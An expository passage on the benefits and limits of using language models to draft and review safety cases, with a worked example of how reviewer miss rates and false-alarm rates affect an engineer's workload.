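Developers can ask a language model to draft a safety case from project documents or to search an existing one for defeaters. In a July 2026 keynote, Shaw discussed several papers, presented at a software architecture conference that year, that had used AI to reconstruct designs from code. The AI largely recovered the modules and their connections, but not the ideas that had led to that structure. A safety case depends on that kind of reasoning. If nobody recorded why SMIRK's developers considered a 7% miss rate acceptable, a model drafting the case could only guess, and reviewers would be less likely to notice a plausible guess than a gap.

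Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their system better, a benefit that automatic drafting could remove.

A model that reviews arguments may be more useful, because an engineer can check each objection. Its value depends on how many flaws it misses and how many false alarms it raises. Suppose an argument has 200 steps, four of them faulty, and the model flags 90% of the faulty steps and 10% of the sound ones. On average, it produces about 23 objections, of which fewer than four are correct. An engineer might accept that workload for a pedestrian braking system, but might also start dismissing objections without reading them properly.

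If the same model writes and reviews an argument, it may miss the same hazard both times. Engineers can measure a reviewer's error rates by planting known flaws in otherwise sound arguments. The results may be too favourable, since flaws that engineers know how to plant are probably easier to find than those they have overlooked.
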